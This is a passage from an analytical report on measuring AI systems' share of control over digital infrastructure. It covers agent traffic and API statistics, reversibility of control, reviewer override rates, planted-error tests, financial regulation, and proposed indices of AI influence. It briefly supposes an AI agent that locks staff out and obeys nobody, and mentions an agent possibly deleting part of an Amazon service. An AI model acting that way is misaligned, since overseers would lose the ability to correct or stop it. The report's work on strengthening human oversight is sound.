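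Muse sent 59% of agent requests in October, and three OpenAI products together sent about 30%. Calculated by company, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, is at least 4,375, far above the US threshold for high concentration. Calculated by product, the minimum is lower, at 3,838, because OpenAI's share is split among three products.

Agent traffic is therefore very highly concentrated but is a tiny share of the total. If each visitor counted as one decision and Packer's 0.2% applied to the same websites, AI agents would add less than 0.02 points to the overall HHI.

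Vendors also disagree about the shares. DataDome, a competitor of HUMAN Security, put Muse at 33% of requests from AI browsers in September, but could detect it for only the last nine days of the month. HUMAN Security's early figure was a daily average of 72%. Estimates of total growth also vary by vendor and period. DataDome reports that AI agent traffic rose 41.5% in the third quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*), while HUMAN Security's October total was about eight times its August level.

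All these counts miss agents that look like people. Detection systems recognise visitors that identify themselves or match a known pattern, and Osmonbekov notes that agents in ordinary browsers often go undetected. The systems also mislabel some people as bots. The true share of agents could be well above 0.2%, but nobody can say by how much.

### Why requests don't measure control

Suppose a patient asks an AI agent to book a clinic appointment. The agent might send twenty requests to read the clinic's calendar and one to book a slot. Only the booking request changes anything. It determines who comes in on Tuesday at ten, but doesn't affect which slots exist or whether the site stays up. A crawler might read a thousand pages on the same site without changing anything.

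HUMAN Security's October data show a similar pattern. Product and search pages received 85% of agents' requests, and checkout pages received 1.9%. In Clarity's data, however, 25% of agent sessions reached a checkout and 20% submitted a form. These results can both be right, because a session contains many requests. If 25% of sessions included one checkout request each, and sessions averaged about 13 requests, checkout pages would receive about 1.9% of all requests. This is only a rough reconciliation, since the two datasets cover different sites and months, but it shows that agents look much more like active buyers when sessions are counted instead of requests.

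Even an agent that completes a purchase controls only that purchase, not the shop. The shop's software accepts or rejects the order, and the owner can later change the price or block the agent.

A lot of automated traffic has no effect. Galilee, Papper and Galloni found in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that well-behaved bots send billions of requests for pages that haven't changed since the last visit. One person can also cause many requests. Sandi Besen of IBM Research gives the example of a research agent that runs about 20 searches to answer one question.

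Some of the traffic is mislabelled. In Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare* (2026), the website consultant Slobodan Manic examines roughly 3,000 requests that Cloudflare's dashboard counted as AI crawler traffic to Manic's own site in one day. About half came under the name of Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web. But most of those were for passwords and security keys instead of articles, so they almost certainly came from a scanner searching for credentials. This is one small website on one day, and Manic couldn't check the addresses that the requests came from, but the same mislabelling could affect larger totals.

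Web traffic counts also leave out most of the AI systems that do run infrastructure. An agent that maintains the clinic's server works through an administrator's account, so it may never open the clinic's website. If Kiro did delete part of an Amazon service in December 2025, that action had far more effect than a million page views, but Cloudflare's count of bots would not have included it.

Websites can turn crawlers away, and more of them are probably doing so. In the third quarter of 2026, 37% of crawler requests received an error in the 4xx range, which websites use to refuse visitors, up from 14% a year earlier. TechnologyChecker counts these as blocked requests. Some must be requests for pages that don't exist, which produce errors in the same range, but those are unlikely to explain all of such a large increase.

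Cloudflare itself has a lot of this power. More than 20% of the web sits behind its network, and since 2025 it has blocked AI training crawlers on new sites by default unless the owner chooses otherwise. A default set by a few people at one company can therefore determine what millions of crawlers may read. Cloudflare also publishes the best-known bot figures and sells tools for managing bots, which Manic describes as owning "both the meter and the valve". This dual role is a good reason to want a second source, even though the figures may be right.

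### Calls to programming interfaces

An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands that lets one program use another. The clinic's booking site might use one API to take a payment and another to send a text message. API calls are closer to control than page views, because many calls change something.

The available figures come from individual companies, and no independent count seems to exist. According to Osmonbekov, the payments company Stripe reported that agents send 70% of the commands used to reach its data through an API. At Alpaca, a brokerage whose customers trade through an API, agents' share of monthly calls rose from single digits in late 2025 to 30% in the first quarter of 2026. Neither company is typical, since both have customers who adopted agents early.

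As with internet routing, an agent that takes over an API call has usually replaced a script rather than a person. Belson reports that programs written in Go made 20% of automated API requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025, and Python programs made 17%. Developers can use either language for a fixed script or an agent, so these figures don't show how many of these requests a model chose to make.

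Suppose a shop's software makes 1,000 calls a day to a payments API, 990 to check whether payments have arrived and ten to issue refunds. If an agent takes over the checks and an employee still approves each refund, the agent makes 99% of the calls but controls none of the money. An agent that took over only the refunds would control all of them while making 1% of the calls. Stripe and Alpaca could make their figures much more useful by separating calls that read information from calls that change it, and by reporting how many of the changes a person approved.

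Agent use can also be measured in money. The research company PitchBook estimates that only about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly hand to agents now goes through them, or about $200 billion. The startup Forsy estimates that agents directly produce $36 billion of economic value a year. The two estimates use different definitions, and neither covers infrastructure in particular. Rudy Yang, who wrote PitchBook's report, thinks that unsolved problems with payments and liability still keep agents out of much of the online economy.

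### Software code

Code determines what most digital infrastructure does, so it would matter a great deal if AI wrote all of that code. But whoever writes a change isn't always the one who decides whether to adopt it.

According to Google DeepMind's own figures, AI wrote most of its production code (the code in live products), yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, from the news site Decrypt, October 2026). The AI share is therefore over half when measured by authorship, but about 12% when measured by changes that needed no human involvement.

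Neither figure exactly measures the AI share of control. Somebody may still have approved the changes in the 12%, in which case AI didn't decide them alone. And "steer" could cover anything from designing a feature to typing one sentence of instructions. If the AI then made a hundred choices that nobody looked at, it decided more of the result than the 88% indicates.

In a simpler example, a developer asks an AI agent to add online cancellation to the clinic's booking software, and the agent writes 500 lines of code. The developer chose the feature, tested it and put it on the server, so a person decided that patients could cancel online. But the agent may also have chosen how long the system keeps a cancelled patient's details, which the developer never thought about. Neither counting lines of code nor counting approvals would show such a split in control, because the first would attribute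 all of it to the AI and the second would attribute none.

The Google figures also count every change equally, however small its effect. They come from a company that develops AI and employs many of the world's best programmers, so they can't show what happens at a hospital or a small hosting firm. A smaller company might have AI write less of its code but also check less of what AI writes.

### Data

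The best figures on AI and data concern copying. Weiss and colleagues report that 52% of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify in June 2026 were for training AI, up from 22% in spring 2025. By TechnologyChecker's count, only 3.7% of AI crawling in the third quarter came from bots fetching a page in response to a user's request.

A company that copies the clinic's public pages doesn't gain control of the clinic's records. The clinic can still change its opening hours, and the copy then goes out of date. The crawling figures do show that AI developers can read a very large part of the web, and that website owners have limited ways to refuse. Google uses the same crawler for search and AI, so an owner who wants to appear in Google's results can't easily keep the site's content out of Google's AI. According to Weiss and colleagues, Google sends about 88% of the visitors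 who reach websites through referrals, so most owners would lose too many visitors by blocking it. This gives Google's managers, rather than an AI system, real power over other people's data.

To measure AI control over stored data, researchers would need to know in how many databases an AI agent can change or delete records, what share of the changes agents make, and how many of those a person approves first. There don't seem to be any sound figures on this, even from vendors. Companies could work out most of these numbers from their access permissions and database logs, but they have little reason to publish them, since a list of databases that an agent can delete would help attackers.

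Attackers already seem to expect agents to have valuable access. In one day, the scanner on Manic's website requested, among other files, two that store settings for AI agents and coding assistants, one 30 times and the other 24 times. Such files often contain the keys that let an agent reach a company's services, and anyone who steals them can do whatever the agent could. Websites without agents can receive these requests too, so we can't use them to count the databases that agents can reach.

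## Whether people could take control back

Two clinics use the same agent from the same supplier, and at both it makes 95% of the decisions about the booking server. At the first clinic, a technician runs the server by hand for one day every month. At the second, the last technician left three years ago and nobody can find the administrator's password. Both clinics have the same AI share of control and the same effect on any measure of concentration, but only the first could take back control of its server.

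Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, people could in practice take back a task or decision given to an AI system. It needs its own measurements because figures on use and market share show who makes decisions now, not what would happen if people tried to change that. As skilled staff retire, reversibility can fall for years while both figures stay the same.

Moon and Boudreaux, whose coalition metrics measure who can decide an outcome, also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Restoring it would require human expertise, institutional knowledge and what they call deliberative infrastructure, presumably the meetings and procedures people use to make decisions together.

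### The parts of reversibility

To take back its server, a clinic needs five things:

- Somebody must have the formal authority to intervene, under the clinic's own rules and its contract with the supplier.
- That person must have the technical ability, such as a working administrator account that the agent can't lock.
- The clinic must have staff who still know how to do the work, or who can at least judge whether somebody else is doing it properly.
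- There must be a working substitute, which could be another supplier's agent, conventional software, or people with enough hours in the day.
- The cost must be bearable, and the change must happen before the interruption does serious harm.

A clinic that lacks any one of these five parts can't take its server back, so averaging them would be a mistake. A clinic with full marks on four parts and zero on the fifth would average 80%.

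Time is easier to add up, because the steps mostly happen one after another. Suppose the clinic needs six hours to notice that the agent is making mistakes, one hour to reach a manager who can stop it, two hours to get into the server and 15 hours to set up a substitute, for a total of 24 hours. If patients can manage without online booking for only eight hours, even an instant substitute wouldn't be enough, because the first three steps take nine. British financial regulators call such a limit an impact tolerance, meaning the most disruption to an important service that a firm can accept.

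Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, sorts AI systems by what would happen without them. A system is substitutable if another model or provider could replace it with acceptable time and effort. It is degradable if the service could fall back on a simpler method without AI, such as manual work or fixed rules, and stay within its impact tolerance. It is irreducible if there is no workable fallback. Shelby combines these classes with criticality, which is how much an important service depends on the system. Systems that are both critical and irreducible need the most attention, which includes planning how to leave the provider and bringing the system to the notice of the company's board.

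Shelby's scheme puts substitutable and degradable critical systems in the same tier. This makes sense when the goal is to keep a service running, but a measure of human control should separate them. For example, the Pentagon's switch from Claude to other companies' models showed only that Claude was substitutable.

A system can also change class without anyone noticing. In one of Shelby's examples, a financial firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a contact centre that could take over. Because the assistant works well, the firm is tempted to cut the centre's staff. If it cuts too many, the fallback becomes what Shelby calls "fictional", and the assistant is irreducible even if the firm has recorded it otherwise. In another example, a firm replaces the fixed rules that monitored its payments with a machine-learning model and then retires the rules.

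People can be in control of work without doing it themselves. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, consider automation within fixed limits suitable for balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, because no person could act that fast. If an AI doing this went wrong, people could regain control only by switching to conventional software whose rules they had chosen. Testing reversibility would mean testing that software and checking that staff know when to switch to it.

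### Override rates and planted errors

Before people can take anything back, somebody has to notice that something is wrong. The obvious statistic is the override rate, the share of an AI system's proposals that human reviewers reject. Take a reviewer who sees 10,000 proposed changes in a year and approves 99% of them. Three quite different situations could produce that figure:

| Situation | Bad proposals | Bad ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Bad ones approved |
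|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, attentive reviewer | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Poor AI, inattentive reviewer | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 990 |
| Excellent AI, inattentive reviewer | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

The inattentive reviewer rejects one proposal in a hundred more or less at random. In every row the reviewer rejects 100 proposals, but the number of bad changes that reach the server ranges from five to 990. The last row looks almost as safe as the first, but only because the AI is excellent. A faulty model update could produce the second row's results overnight.

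The formula shows why the override rate can't separate the three:

Override rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f

Here b is the fraction of proposals that are bad, d is the fraction of bad proposals that the reviewer rejects, and f is the fraction of good proposals that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Only the override rate is known, and it isn't enough to work out the other three. A fall in the override rate from 3% to 1% could mean that the AI has improved or that the reviewer has stopped reading the proposals.

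Testers can measure d directly by planting errors. They add, say, 100 proposals they know to be bad and count how many the reviewer rejects. The attentive reviewer in the table would reject about 95 of them, and the inattentive reviewer about 1.

If testers also recheck a sample of the reviewer's decisions on good proposals, they can estimate f. They can then work out how often the AI is wrong:

b = (override rate − f) / (d − f)

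For the attentive reviewer this gives (0.01 − 0.0005) / (0.95 − 0.0005), or 1%, which is correct. For the inattentive reviewer, d and f are both 0.01, so the formula divides zero by zero. When someone rejects good and bad proposals at the same rate, their rejections provide no information about the AI.

Small tests can mislead. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If the reviewer catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to 82% to 95%.

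The testers also have to make sure that a planted change never runs. If the reviewer approves the deletion of the patient database, the software must quietly block it. Planted errors can also alter the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. In the first row of the table, adding 100 of them would double the number of bad proposals, and a reviewer who noticed might start paying more attention. Spreading them over a longer period would help, but the result would take longer.

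A commenter on the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that such tests tend to cover failures that testers expect and can easily set up. A reviewer might catch every planted firewall mistake but miss a kind of fault nobody had imagined. Testers could partly correct for this by reusing real faults that other organisations discovered late. Nobody seems to have published detection rates for people who review agents that run infrastructure, so it is unclear whether the typical reviewer is closer to the first row or the second.

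In the many systems where no one reviews each decision, the fault itself may be hard to see. Shelby describes silent degradation, in which a model keeps answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse. For example, when a lender starts serving a new type of customer, its credit model might misjudge them while outage monitoring shows no problem.

Shelby therefore wants firms to set limits on wrong answers as well as on downtime, and to give the model test cases with known answers. These resemble planted errors, but they test the AI instead of the person. A firm that reaches the model through an outside company's interface will find this harder, since the company may change the model without telling anyone.

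### Running a service without its AI

A reviewer who catches every error may still not know how to run the server. The most direct way to find out whether people can run it is to switch the AI off and let them try. Shelby argues that human oversight protects a service only if there are enough staff to take over, they can do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to stay competent. Sharma and Pursiainen also call for substantial investment in exercises and simulations, partly because stress and too much information worsen human judgement in a crisis.

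In an exercise, the clinic could suspend the agent's account one morning and leave the staff in charge until evening. Useful measures include how long the staff take to make their first successful change, what share of the normal work they finish, how many mistakes they make and how large a backlog they leave.

The result of an exercise depends on the day it is held. Suppose the agent handles 30 problems on a typical Sunday and 120 on a typical Monday, and the staff can handle 40 a day by hand. The clinic would pass on Sunday but leave 80 problems unsolved on Monday, and five such Mondays in a row would leave a backlog of 400. Exercises should therefore cover busy periods, even though managers least want to hold them then.

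An organisation can also pass its own exercise and still fail in a real emergency, because others need the same substitute at the same time. Suppose a thousand clinics all name one contractor as their fallback, and the contractor can serve 20 clinics at a time. Each clinic would pass an exercise held alone, but if a fault in a shared model hit them all on the same day, 980 would have no fallback. In this case, concentration does make control harder to take back. Shelby notes that no single firm can fully see such shared dependence, so someone who can see the whole sector has to look for it.

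To run an exercise, the clinic has to pay for staff time and accept slower service. A hospital can't switch off a system that patients' lives depend on for an exercise. Practising on a copy of the system costs less and is safer, but it leaves out the impatient callers and the real backlog. Between exercises, the clinic also has to keep paying people for skills it rarely uses, so a competitor that lets those skills go will look more efficient until there is a failure.

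Accidental outages provide some of the same evidence as planned tests. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in how much returns varied, and in the gap between buying and selling prices. This finding suggests that enough investors used ChatGPT for its absence to affect markets. It doesn't show how well those investors could have managed during a month-long outage.

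### What financial regulators measure

Financial regulators have done some of the most detailed work on dependence, because one supplier's failure could stop many banks at once. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, proposed a set of indicators for dependence on outside AI suppliers in October 2025. This is a selection:

| What regulators want to know | Possible indicators |
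|---|---|
| How much firms use outside AI | Share of AI applications that other companies supply; reports of incidents at AI suppliers |
| Criticality | Number of critical AI applications from outside suppliers; AI services named in firms' recovery plans |
| Concentration | Number of critical AI services that rely on one supplier or a closely connected group |
| Substitutability | Cost and time to switch; relative price and performance of AI services; number of competitive suppliers |
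| Importance to the system | Number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations use outside AI |

The Board defines a service as critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. The same AI service can therefore be critical to one bank but not to another.

Substitutability comes closest to reversibility, and regulators have studied it least. The Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It found little evidence that any respondent evaluated the substitutability of AI services in depth. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often.

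Some of the suggested indicators are also weak substitutes for a test. For example, public rankings of AI models can show that a bank's model has a rival of similar price and quality, but not whether the bank could switch to it in a weekend or whether its staff could work without either model.

Most of the data come from the firms themselves. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), described by the Board, outside companies had implemented 33% of AI uses in British finance, up from 17% in 2022. Firms rated about 16% of these third-party uses as highly material. But a firm that has never tried working without a system may not know how much the system matters. Firms also count differently, since some classify a bought model they have modified as their own and others don't.

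### Which suppliers regulators have designated

The European Union addressed its concern about suppliers in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT). ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU's three financial supervisors collect these registers and use them to assess each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in supporting critical or important functions, and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers that the supervisors consider critical can respond before the final decision.

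The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that it has 19 companies, including large cloud providers, data centres, network operators and suppliers of specialised financial technology. The companies include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and Orange, according to National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

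Specialist AI developers may be the next companies to come under direct oversight. Officials discussing DORA in Paris on 2 December 2026 expected this, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). It is less certain how much power this would give the authorities. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited, even though DORA's third-party list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries.

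The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) lists two factors that ministers must consider: how material the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of firms that use them. Unlike the EU's criteria, these don't explicitly include substitutability, although a supplier that all firms could quickly replace would be unlikely to threaten the financial system.

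The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, bringing the total to nine.

All four cloud companies also sell access to AI models, but none of the nine suppliers is a specialist AI developer. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

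British regulators can now gather information from these nine suppliers, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. These powers should make a failure at a supplier less likely or shorter, but they don't make a bank's staff any more able to manage without the supplier. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that each financial firm remains responsible for contingency planning.

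Some firms do more than plan. Form3, a payments company, told Wraight's newspaper that it runs its services on several clouds at once. A company that does this tests its substitute every day, at least for the loss of one cloud.

Both regimes mainly track who provides a service, and neither directly measures what AI decides. One bank might use a supplier's model to summarise complaints about payments, while another lets the same model approve the payments. The two contracts could look much alike in a register, even though only the second bank has handed over control of money. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* says that firms in Britain must report more detail from 2027, but the added data will still be about their suppliers.

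The Financial Stability Board suggests that regulators monitor how far firms' AI systems automate decisions and how often people take part. It lists this under model governance, separately from the indicators for supplier dependence. The data would be more useful together, because a regulator could then find cases where an AI system decides without a person, the service is critical, and the firm has no replacement for the system.

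### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Outside finance, the EU's AI Act will impose oversight duties on some AI systems in infrastructure. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is one whose failure could endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the infrastructure. The clinic's booking agent probably wouldn't qualify, but a system that controls the fire alarms in a large data centre is more likely to.

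The Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, and to identify suitable oversight measures, but it doesn't ban full automation. Where relevant, the measures include built-in limits that the system can't override, a system that responds to its human operator, and overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Of the clinic's five requirements, the Act covers formal authority, technical ability and part of what staff need to know.

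The duties don't apply yet. The EU planned to apply them to high-risk uses such as these from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, which includes critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

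An organisation could have a trained and authorised overseer and still be unable to run the service without the AI. Shelby's main criticism of laws like the AI Act is that they focus on whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, but do not address whether the service could continue without it.

The Act also requires documentation and incident reports for high-risk systems, which should give regulators more information. But overseers can only report incidents they notice, so inattentive overseers will file fewer reports. Override logs, planted-error results and exercise times would help distinguish a safe system from an unwatched one. For now, the organisations that run the systems hold any such records, and those with the worst results have the least reason to publish them.

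## Proposals for a combined index

A health minister responsible for thousands of clinics may prefer a single number to separate figures on AI decisions, suppliers, planted errors and exercises, because it would be easier to follow. Statisticians call a number that combines different kinds of measurement a composite indicator, or index. Researchers have proposed several indices of AI's influence, and at least one project already publishes a score.

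An index of AI control over digital infrastructure would have to reflect what share of control AI systems hold, how concentrated that control is, how similarly the systems behave, and whether people could take control back. None of the proposals covers all four.

### Autonomy multiplied by coupling

*AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (Nogay, 2026) comes closest to this report's subject. Nogay, an electrical engineer at Bursa Uludag University in Turkey, wants to identify when AI stops being a tool and becomes part of how infrastructure works. Electricity made a similar transition when factory owners rearranged their plants around electric motors.

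The Autonomy Index is an average of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

AIx = (D + E + R + M) / 4

D is decision independence, the proportion of operational decisions the system executes without human override. E is how far the system carries out its own actions. R is how well it adjusts to new data in real time, and M is its ability to modify its own model without outside reprogramming.

The Infrastructure Coupling Coefficient multiplies three more scores:

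ICC = energy penetration × data dependence × physical penetration

These stand for how deeply AI has entered energy infrastructure, how much it depends on data infrastructure, and how far it is embedded in physical systems. Multiplying the two results gives what Nogay calls the Technological Transition Potential:

TTP = AIx × ICC

For smart electricity grids, Nogay gives an AIx of 0.65 and an ICC of 0.75. Their product is about 0.49, compared with 0.64 for manufacturing, 0.40 for finance and 0.27 for research laboratories. Nogay describes these values as illustrative, so they aren't evidence that AI controls manufacturing more than finance.

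In Nogay's proposal, a technology enters the new regime when its TTP exceeds a threshold, τ, but Nogay gives no value for τ. Nogay labels manufacturing as past the threshold and smart grids as only near it, so τ would have to lie between 0.49 and 0.64.

The formula has two serious faults as a measure of control over digital infrastructure. Suppose AI makes and executes every decision in a national login service, which gives it an AIx of 1. If the service has no physical penetration, its ICC is zero, and so is its TTP:

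1 × (1 × 1 × 0) = 0

Nogay gives financial systems a low physical score because they affect the material world only indirectly, and the same is true of a login service. Even if the service scored 0.05 because it runs on physical computers, its TTP would be only 0.05, although its failure might stop work at half the country's public offices.

The formula also does not include the number of controllers. The seven scores, and therefore the TTP, can be the same whether a thousand clinics each run their own agent or one company's agent runs all their servers.

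A less obvious problem with averaging is that an AI system that makes every decision can get the same AIx as one that makes none. A system that makes and executes every decision and adapts in real time, but can't modify its own model, has an AIx of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. If people make every decision, while the AI carries them out, adapts its methods and retrains itself, D is 0 and the other scores are 1, so the AIx is again 0.75.

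D itself has the weakness of any override rate, because it doesn't show whether anyone reads the proposals.

Nogay also models how the scores might change over time. In the model, autonomy and coupling each grow slowly, then quickly, then level off, and their product, the TTP, rises more steeply than either. If both go from 0.3 to 0.6, the TTP quadruples from 0.09 to 0.36. The steeper rise comes from multiplying the two scores, and only measurements could show whether real infrastructure changes this way.

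### Power between groups

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 conference paper, start from a theory of power instead of a formula. They use the political scientist Robert Dahl's analysis of how one party, A, gets another party, B, to do something. It has four main dimensions:

- **Bases** are the resources A can use, such as data, money or computers.
- **Means** are the ways A can use them, such as passing a law or withdrawing a service.
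- **Scope** is the range of B's actions that A can influence.
- **Degree** is how much A can change the probability that B takes a particular action.

Suppose a cloud host wants a clinic to sign a more expensive contract. The host's base is its ownership of the servers, and its means is a threat to end the service. The scope includes signing the contract. If the threat raises the chance that the clinic signs from 10% to 90%, the degree is 80 percentage points.

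Kim and colleagues add the costs to A and B, and the domain of A's power, meaning how many others A has power over or how important they are. The costs are useful for infrastructure because a clinic that would lose its patient records by refusing is much more dependent than one that could move them overnight.

The index would describe each group's power over each other group separately, since A's power over B can differ from B's power over A. Four groups (academia, civil society, the technology sector and government) make 12 relationships, and six dimensions for each make 72 entries. Kim and colleagues suggest that the final index could split the technology sector into ten actors, which would raise the total to 936. That might reveal one company's dominance, which a single entry for the whole sector would hide, but it would require data for all 936 entries.

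Kim and colleagues recommend choosing the indicators through a process based on the Delphi method, which collects expert opinions in rounds. Facilitators would recruit people from all four groups and begin with an open discussion of whether the index is feasible. The experts would then answer questions about which actors to include, what to measure and where to find the data. After each round they would see a summary of the answers and could revise their own, until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity, a main feature of the method, matters here because a campaigner might otherwise defer to a famous professor or a large company.

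Kim and colleagues have completed the conceptual framework but haven't calculated any scores. Their plan follows the ten steps in the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), and the framework is the first step.

The proposed index measures the power of groups of people and organisations rather than algorithms, because it defines power as a relation among human actors and aims to make powerful groups easier to hold to account. This choice also suits some of the worst cases of concentrated power. If a chief executive ordered obedient AI agents to turn patients away, a score for the agents' own power might stay the same, but this index could show the executive's power over the patients.

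The drawback is that the index has no way to record power held by an AI system. If a clinic's AI agent locked everyone out and obeyed nobody, the clinic would lose power but no group would gain it. The index could therefore detect a few people taking control more easily than it could detect AI systems operating outside anyone's control.

### The gradual disempowerment metrics

The authors who developed the gradual disempowerment hypothesis are interested in almost the opposite quantity, which is how much influence people as a whole still have. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, propose metrics for three parts of society:

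- **Economy:** AI's share of national income, separate from the shares of labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; how much AI systems spend without supervision; and how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people.
- **Culture:** the proportion of widely consumed content that AI mainly creates; how common and deep relationships between people and AI are; and how the transmission of culture changes as AI spreads.
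- **Politics:** the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can understand it; AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security forces; and whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

Unsupervised spending may be the easiest of these to apply to infrastructure. If a clinic's monthly cloud bill is $3,000, and $300 of that is for extra computing capacity its agent rented without approval, the unsupervised share is 10%. The clinic could work this out from its invoices and approval records. Legislative complexity is a much weaker sign, since tax codes were hard to understand long before AI.

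Kulveit and colleagues offer no formula for combining the metrics. They want researchers to study how AI influence in one part of society affects the others, where the tipping points are, and how to tell AI that strengthens people from AI that displaces them. The last question is a problem for nearly every metric on the list. For example, AI's share of corporate decisions could rise in either case.

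The public website *Tracking AI Influence* is a dashboard version of this idea. It aims to monitor AI's growing influence over economic, cultural and social systems, and presents key indicators alongside news about AI in government, business and society. A dashboard can be updated as evidence arrives, without first deciding how to weight culture against politics. But this one covers society as a whole, so a change in its indicators wouldn't show whether AI had taken over a network or a server.

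*Who's in Charge?* is an example of more direct monitoring. It graded real conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, by their potential to disempower the user. One scale rates a case as severe when a user hands over many decisions and actions in several areas of life. Another rates reliance as moderate when a user has difficulty functioning without AI. Chatbot conversations differ greatly from server administration, but measuring what people delegate separately from how well they could manage alone would be just as useful there.

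In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) goes further than the dashboard and proposes a formula for the cultural part. The Cultural Human Influence Index is a weighted sum of four scores for a country or region: how much popular content people create, how many decisions about what audiences see have meaningful human oversight, how much social time people spend with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse AI-generated content is compared with human work. Citizen assemblies would set the weights. Sahoo gives no results for any country and leaves testing to future research.

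In this scheme, a fall of more than a set number of percentage points in any score within 12 months would trigger a regulatory review. Using individual scores rather than the total is sensible, because a gain in one score could cancel a loss in another. But the rule could miss the slow change it is meant to catch. If the limit were five points, a score could fall by four points every year for a decade, losing 40 points in all, without triggering a review.

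### A score that already exists

thinkwright's *AI Delegation Curve* is further along than any of these proposals, since it publishes both a score and the underlying data. In the second quarter of 2026 the score was 45.8 out of 100, up 8.1 points since 2025. It covers nine areas of work: content moderation, trading, software development, customer support, lending, medical diagnosis, legal work, recruitment and education.

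The project collects figures from surveys, company reports and public databases, and converts each to a scale from 0 to 100. It scores each of nine areas by taking a weighted average of these figures, then takes a weighted average of the nine scores. When the method changes, the project can recalculate earlier scores, but it keeps the old ones available for checking.

None of the nine areas covers the operation of networks or servers, although one of them, software development, is related. The indicators also combine cases where AI makes the decision, such as an automated moderation system deleting a post, with cases where a person may still make every decision, such as a lawyer using AI to find old cases.

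*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which scores companies and industries, directly measures AI's role in decisions but has a similar problem. A company scores 1 if people make all its recurring decisions, 5 if AI recommends 10–30% of them and people must approve, and 9 if more than 55% are fully automated and people review only exceptions. The scale combines how many decisions involve AI with how much authority the AI has, so no score fits a company where AI recommends 80% of decisions and a person approves every one.

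### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | AI share of control | Concentration | Correlated behaviour | Reversibility | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nogay | Partly, through decision independence | No | No | No | Formula with illustrative values |
| Kim and colleagues | No, only the power of people and organisations | Partly, through each actor's power over others | No | Partly, through the cost of refusing | Concept and a planned expert process |
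| Kulveit and colleagues | Partly, through corporate decisions and unsupervised spending | No | No | Partly, through whether democratic mechanisms still work | List of metrics |
| *Tracking AI Influence* | Partly, as influence on society | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim | Public dashboard |
| Sahoo | Partly, for decisions about what audiences see | No | Partly, through the diversity of AI content | Partly, through the authority to override | Formula without data |
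| thinkwright | Partly, often through adoption figures | No | No | No | Published score |

The columns for concentration and correlated behaviour are the emptiest, with one partial entry each. Sahoo's diversity score comes closest to measuring correlated behaviour, but varied content doesn't show that models would fail at different times. Two models could write in different styles and still make the same mistake with a firewall.

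Adding up the columns wouldn't produce a complete index either. The proposals describe different things (a power grid, a relationship between two groups, a country's culture), so their scores can't be averaged. Moon and Boudreaux's coalition metrics would supply some of what is missing for individual decisions, but they don't measure whether a coalition's members behave alike.

### Choosing weights and a formula

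Even with perfect data on all four tests, the result would depend on how somebody combined them. Take two imaginary countries, with scores from 0 to 100 where higher means more cause for concern:

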